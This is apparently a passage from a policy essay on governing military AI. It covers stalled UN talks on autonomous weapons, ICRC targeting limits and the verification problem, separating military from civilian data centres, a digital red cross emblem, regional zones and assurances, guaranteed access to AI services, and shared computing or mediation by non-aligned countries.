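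The convention works by consensus, so any one member can block a decision (Associated Press, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes the drafting in a newsletter whose publisher campaigns for a treaty. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, square brackets marked all the operative parts of the text as disputed. At 2 a.m. on Saturday, after a string of concessions, Russia was still refusing to accept the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions".

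Russia contends that existing law governs autonomous weapons, while the United States prefers voluntary norms. Jurist reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, pushed hardest for a binding protocol, and that the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it.

China's view matters more than Russia's in a US–China deadlock. In a 2022 working paper, China described unacceptable weapons as lethal ones that act with no human involvement from start to finish, cannot be switched off, kill indiscriminately and evolve by themselves. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban limited to these weapons would restrain almost no army.

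ICRC (2026), a working paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, goes much further. It proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to objects that are military *by nature*, such as tanks. A data centre would not qualify, because it becomes military only through its use. An autonomous weapon could therefore never decide by itself that a bank's servers were helping an army. This restriction would help bystanders more than any other part of the proposal, though a commander could still order the strike. People probably chose the targets for Iran's drones, in which case such a treaty would not have saved Amazon's data centres.

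Supporters have a good argument for acting early. In 1995, members of the same convention banned blinding laser weapons before armies relied on them. Activists told the Associated Press that drones that can strike independently have appeared only in some instances so far. The ICRC warns that the risks will be far harder to contain once such weapons are widespread.

Verification is the main difficulty. Under a 1987 treaty that banned some nuclear missiles, inspectors measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical from outside. Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI has no comparable test. A drone that waits for a person's approval before attacking might stop doing so overnight after a software update, and no inspector could see the change from outside. They suggest that it may be too soon for agreed limits, and that rivals could begin with confidence-building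 measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation. For instance, a government could announce tests in advance or tell others which decisions it reserves for people. These measures would restrain rivals less than a treaty, but rivals might actually adopt them.

Løvold thinks supporters must now seek a treaty outside the convention, as governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Such a treaty can still put pressure on non-members by making a weapon disreputable. But Small Wars Journal's *Porcupines, Silicon, and Alliances* (2026) notes that Finland, which borders Russia, has withdrawn from the landmine ban. A country that expects to fight a non-member has a strong reason to leave, and a treaty among non-aligned states alone would mostly disarm the countries it was meant to protect.

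### Keeping military work out of civilian data centres

Additional Protocol I requires governments to keep military objectives away from densely populated areas as far as feasible. The Red Cross has urged them to apply the same idea to computing by separating military data and networks from civilian ones. No treaty specifically requires this separation.

Giving military and civilian customers separate accounts on the same machines protects secrets, but a missile would still hit both customers' computing. Putting their machines in separate halls is little better, since most lawyers would treat the whole building as one target. An army would have to use its own building, preferably some distance away and with its own power and cooling, for the civilian facilities to keep their legal protection.

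Moving military computing into separate buildings need not be prohibitively expensive. If it takes up 5 percent of a region's computing and the move doubles its cost, the total bill rises by 5 percent. Armies have better reasons than cost to object. Commercial clouds give them the newest models and let them add thousands of machines in a crisis, which is partly why the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $9 billion with four cloud companies in 2022. A separate building is also easier for an enemy to find, and some commanders may prefer their computing to be hard to distinguish from that of banks and delivery apps.

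A host country can do much of this by itself. It could license data centres on the condition that they do no foreign military work, inspect their customer records and fine violators. Cloud companies would resist, since they promise customers confidentiality, and a superpower might refuse to let a foreign inspector near its army's files. But the host would only need to identify the customer, without reading its files. The protection doesn't require the rivals to trust each other, and a third country that keeps the two kinds of work apart would not be exposed if a rival mixed them in its own country.

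An attacker still has to believe that a data centre is civilian. If a government published inspection reports, perhaps with inspectors from countries that both rivals trust, a cautious attacker would find it harder to claim honest doubt. The reports would do much less to stop an attacker that doesn't need an excuse. Iran presented its later strikes on Amazon as punishment, and striking a data centre that holds ordinary shoppers' data would serve that purpose as well as striking any other.

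### A red cross for computers

A pilot who sees a red cross painted on a hospital's roof knows not to bomb it, but a hacker breaking into the hospital's servers sees no such marking. The Red Cross has been working on a digital emblem since 2020. It would be a signal attached to a server, an internet address or a file, and software could check for it automatically before doing damage.

Attackers will look for a digital emblem only if looking doesn't give them away, so a hospital can't require visitors to identify themselves before showing it. The emblem also has to be hard to forge. In one design, from researchers in Switzerland and Germany, a hospital publishes a digitally signed statement that it is protected, and governments or the Red Cross add signatures confirming that the hospital is what it claims to be. Anyone can copy the statement, but it names the addresses it covers, so it is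 useless on another machine.

At a conference in October 2024, governments and Red Cross societies encouraged further work on the digital emblem. The following year, the body that writes many of the internet's technical standards set up a group to draft a standard for it. The digital emblem does not yet have the legal force of the painted one, and giving it that force would probably take an amendment to Additional Protocol I or a new treaty. The political obstacles are smaller than for rules on autonomous weapons, since few governments openly want to attack hospitals.

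The strongest objection to the emblem is that it could help criminals. Ransomware gangs want victims who urgently need their files back, and a public list of hospital servers might make such victims easier to find. Supporters can reply that these gangs already find hospitals easily, and that the emblem is meant for soldiers and state hackers who have orders to obey the law. It could also prevent accidents, since self-spreading malware could be written to leave marked systems alone. The emblem seems worthwhile on balance, although its value depends on how many attackers would spare hospitals if they could recognise them.

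A digital red cross emblem would cover very little of what a bystander population depends on. The red cross protects medical services and relief work, so banks, phone networks and payment apps could not use it. Many hospitals also rent space on cloud servers shared with other customers. The emblem might persuade a hacker to leave a hospital's files alone, but it would not protect the building from a drone.

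### Zones and assurances

No region has declared itself free of AI weapons the way Latin America did with nuclear weapons in the Treaty of Tlatelolco, but there is some political support to build on. Latin American and Caribbean governments called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons at a 2023 meeting in Costa Rica, and West African governments did the same in Sierra Leone in 2024. Both groups wanted a worldwide rule, and neither asked the great powers for special promises to its own region.

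A zone would have to define what it excludes, which is much harder for AI than for warheads because the chips and models in a targeting system are also used in phones and hospitals. Members could more easily ban particular activities: basing foreign autonomous weapons on their soil, testing them there, or running another country's targeting from local data centres. In return, the United States and China would promise not to attack members' computing systems with missiles or cyberattacks as long as members kept to those limits.

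The rivals have made a few similar promises. In 2015 the UN General Assembly, with American, Chinese and Russian support, endorsed a voluntary norm that states should not breach their legal obligations by damaging one another's critical infrastructure through cyberattacks. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither promise provides for inspections, but both suggest that a rival may accept a limit it has little wish to cross, even during a deadlock.

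Ukraine's experience is the strongest argument against relying on assurances. In 1994 it agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders and not to use force against it. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. The United States and Britain had promised to seek action by the UN Security Council in some circumstances, but not to defend Ukraine. Such an assurance puts little at stake beyond the promiser's reputation.

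A promise not to sabotage data centres in bystander countries could be worthwhile where neither rival needs anything. The United States would give up little by making this promise to Paraguay. A promise covering Malaysia or the UAE, where large AI projects are under way, would matter more to the people there but would be harder to get. Bystander governments could start with a step they control, which is refusing to host foreign military AI. This would remove one reason to attack them, whether or not the rivals ever sign anything.

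### Guaranteed access to AI services

After Washington's order shut off Anthropic's two best models in June 2026, governments that depend on American AI had an obvious reason to ask for a promise that they would not be cut off too. Stanford FSI describes a possible bargain in which the United States offers assured access to its most advanced AI in exchange for commitments on safety and security. The idea is still at the stage of workshop discussions and research, far from a treaty, and no such general guarantee is in force.

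Both sides have reasons to resist the bargain. According to Stanford FSI, other governments often do not see the United States as a credible long-term partner, and without trust, a guarantee is worth less than having something to withhold in return. Many of them also care less about catastrophic risks from AI than about jobs and dependence, so the commitments Washington wants may seem irrelevant to them. Washington has a serious reason to refuse an absolute promise. A model that can find unknown software flaws is dangerous in the wrong hands, and a government may need to act the same day it discovers a new misuse.

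A narrower guarantee would avoid much of this conflict. It could exclude the newest models and cover only the services that hospitals, water companies and payment systems already use. The supplier could still end a service but would have to give customers enough notice to move elsewhere. If it found a dangerous flaw in a model, it could immediately switch to an older one, so hospitals would keep working.

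Food trade offers a precedent. In 2022 members of the World Trade Organization, including the United States and China, agreed not to apply export bans to food that the UN's World Food Programme buys for humanitarian use, but they kept the right to restrict other exports. The exemption was easy to accept partly because the purchases were small and the buyer was neutral. An exemption for hospital software would probably need similar limits, and a way to prevent military users from registering as medical ones.

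Competition between the United States and China could help enforce an access guarantee. A customer notices a complete shutdown within hours, and if Washington broke its promise, Chinese companies would gladly take the business. Beijing would have the same worry about American companies. This makes the guarantee unusual among these proposals, because the rivalry gives each side a reason to keep its word. The effect weakens if switching suppliers takes a long time or if the two suppliers' models stop being close substitutes. It fails if the supplier secretly slows the service instead of stopping it.

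A government should probably prioritize having its own copy of a downloadable model over the supplier's guarantee, because the copy keeps working if the supplier breaks the guarantee.

### What non-aligned countries could do together

Countries can insure against losing their computing more cheaply by sharing spare capacity. If ten countries of equal size each keep a tenth of their computing spare and one loses all of its own, the other nine can lend it nine-tenths of what it had. To be equally safe alone, it would have to own almost a second set of computers and leave them idle. But sharing works only if the countries don't all lose their supply together. If all ten rent from the same American company, an order like the one in June could cut them all off at once. The members would have to own the chips, or at least buy from different suppliers.

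An AI bank could hold chips and downloadable models for countries cut off from their usual suppliers, much as an existing nuclear fuel bank holds uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened that bank in Kazakhstan in 2017, with room for 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. Countries that meet the agency's conditions can buy fuel from it if they lose their normal supply for political reasons. Donors included the United States, the European Union, the UAE and Kuwait. An AI bank would need continued funding for restocking, because models are outdated within a year, whereas uranium keeps for decades.

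A more ambitious plan is a "third stack", a set of AI systems that middle powers would build from open models and varied hardware to avoid depending on either superpower. Stanford FSI judges that it could work only if a coalition agreed on common standards for buying AI and pooled its members' spending. Each member would be tempted to take a better private deal and leave the others to sustain the project. Washington might also see the coalition as a threat to American security and offer such deals to break it up. A modest pool of spare machines would alarm the superpowers less, and members could set one up without having to agree on plans for a whole industry.

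In late November 2026, a UN General Assembly committee approved a draft resolution affirming the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI, by 79 votes to 57 with 47 abstentions, over American and European objections, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The resolution may give smaller countries a better place to discuss AI, but it can't oblige anyone to supply them with computers.

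A Small Wars Journal article concludes from the cases of Finland, Taiwan and North Korea that no single defence against coercion is enough, and that partnerships protect a country best when it has several. When Finland decided to join NATO in 2022, Russia threatened it before the alliance's guarantee took effect. Finland already belonged to two regional defence groups and to the European Union, which has its own mutual-defence clause, and Britain gave it an interim security declaration. A non-aligned country could likewise belong to a computing pool, a fuel-bank scheme and a regional zone at the same time. But Finland's partners included nuclear powers, and a group of weak states could not offer one another an equally strong deterrent.

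Non-aligned governments can also mediate. Algeria negotiated the release of the Americans held in Tehran in 1981, when Iran and the United States would not deal with each other directly, and Pakistan brokered the ceasefire of April 2026. Mediation can end harm to people whom no treaty protects, but only if both rivals want a way out. It also does not protect the mediator from attack. Iran struck Oman early in the war even though Oman had acted as a go-between.

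Washington and Beijing already talk to each other, so they may need a messenger less than Washington and Tehran did. They might have more use for a neutral investigator. After a cyberattack on a third country's hospitals or power grid, each could blame the other, and neither would accept the other's evidence. In 2017 Microsoft proposed an independent body to establish who was behind such attacks. Non-aligned countries could staff one and give it access to their own networks. American or Chinese intelligence agencies would often hold the best evidence and be reluctant to share it, so the investigators would leave some cases unsolved. But when they did trace an attack, someone could respond to the breach.
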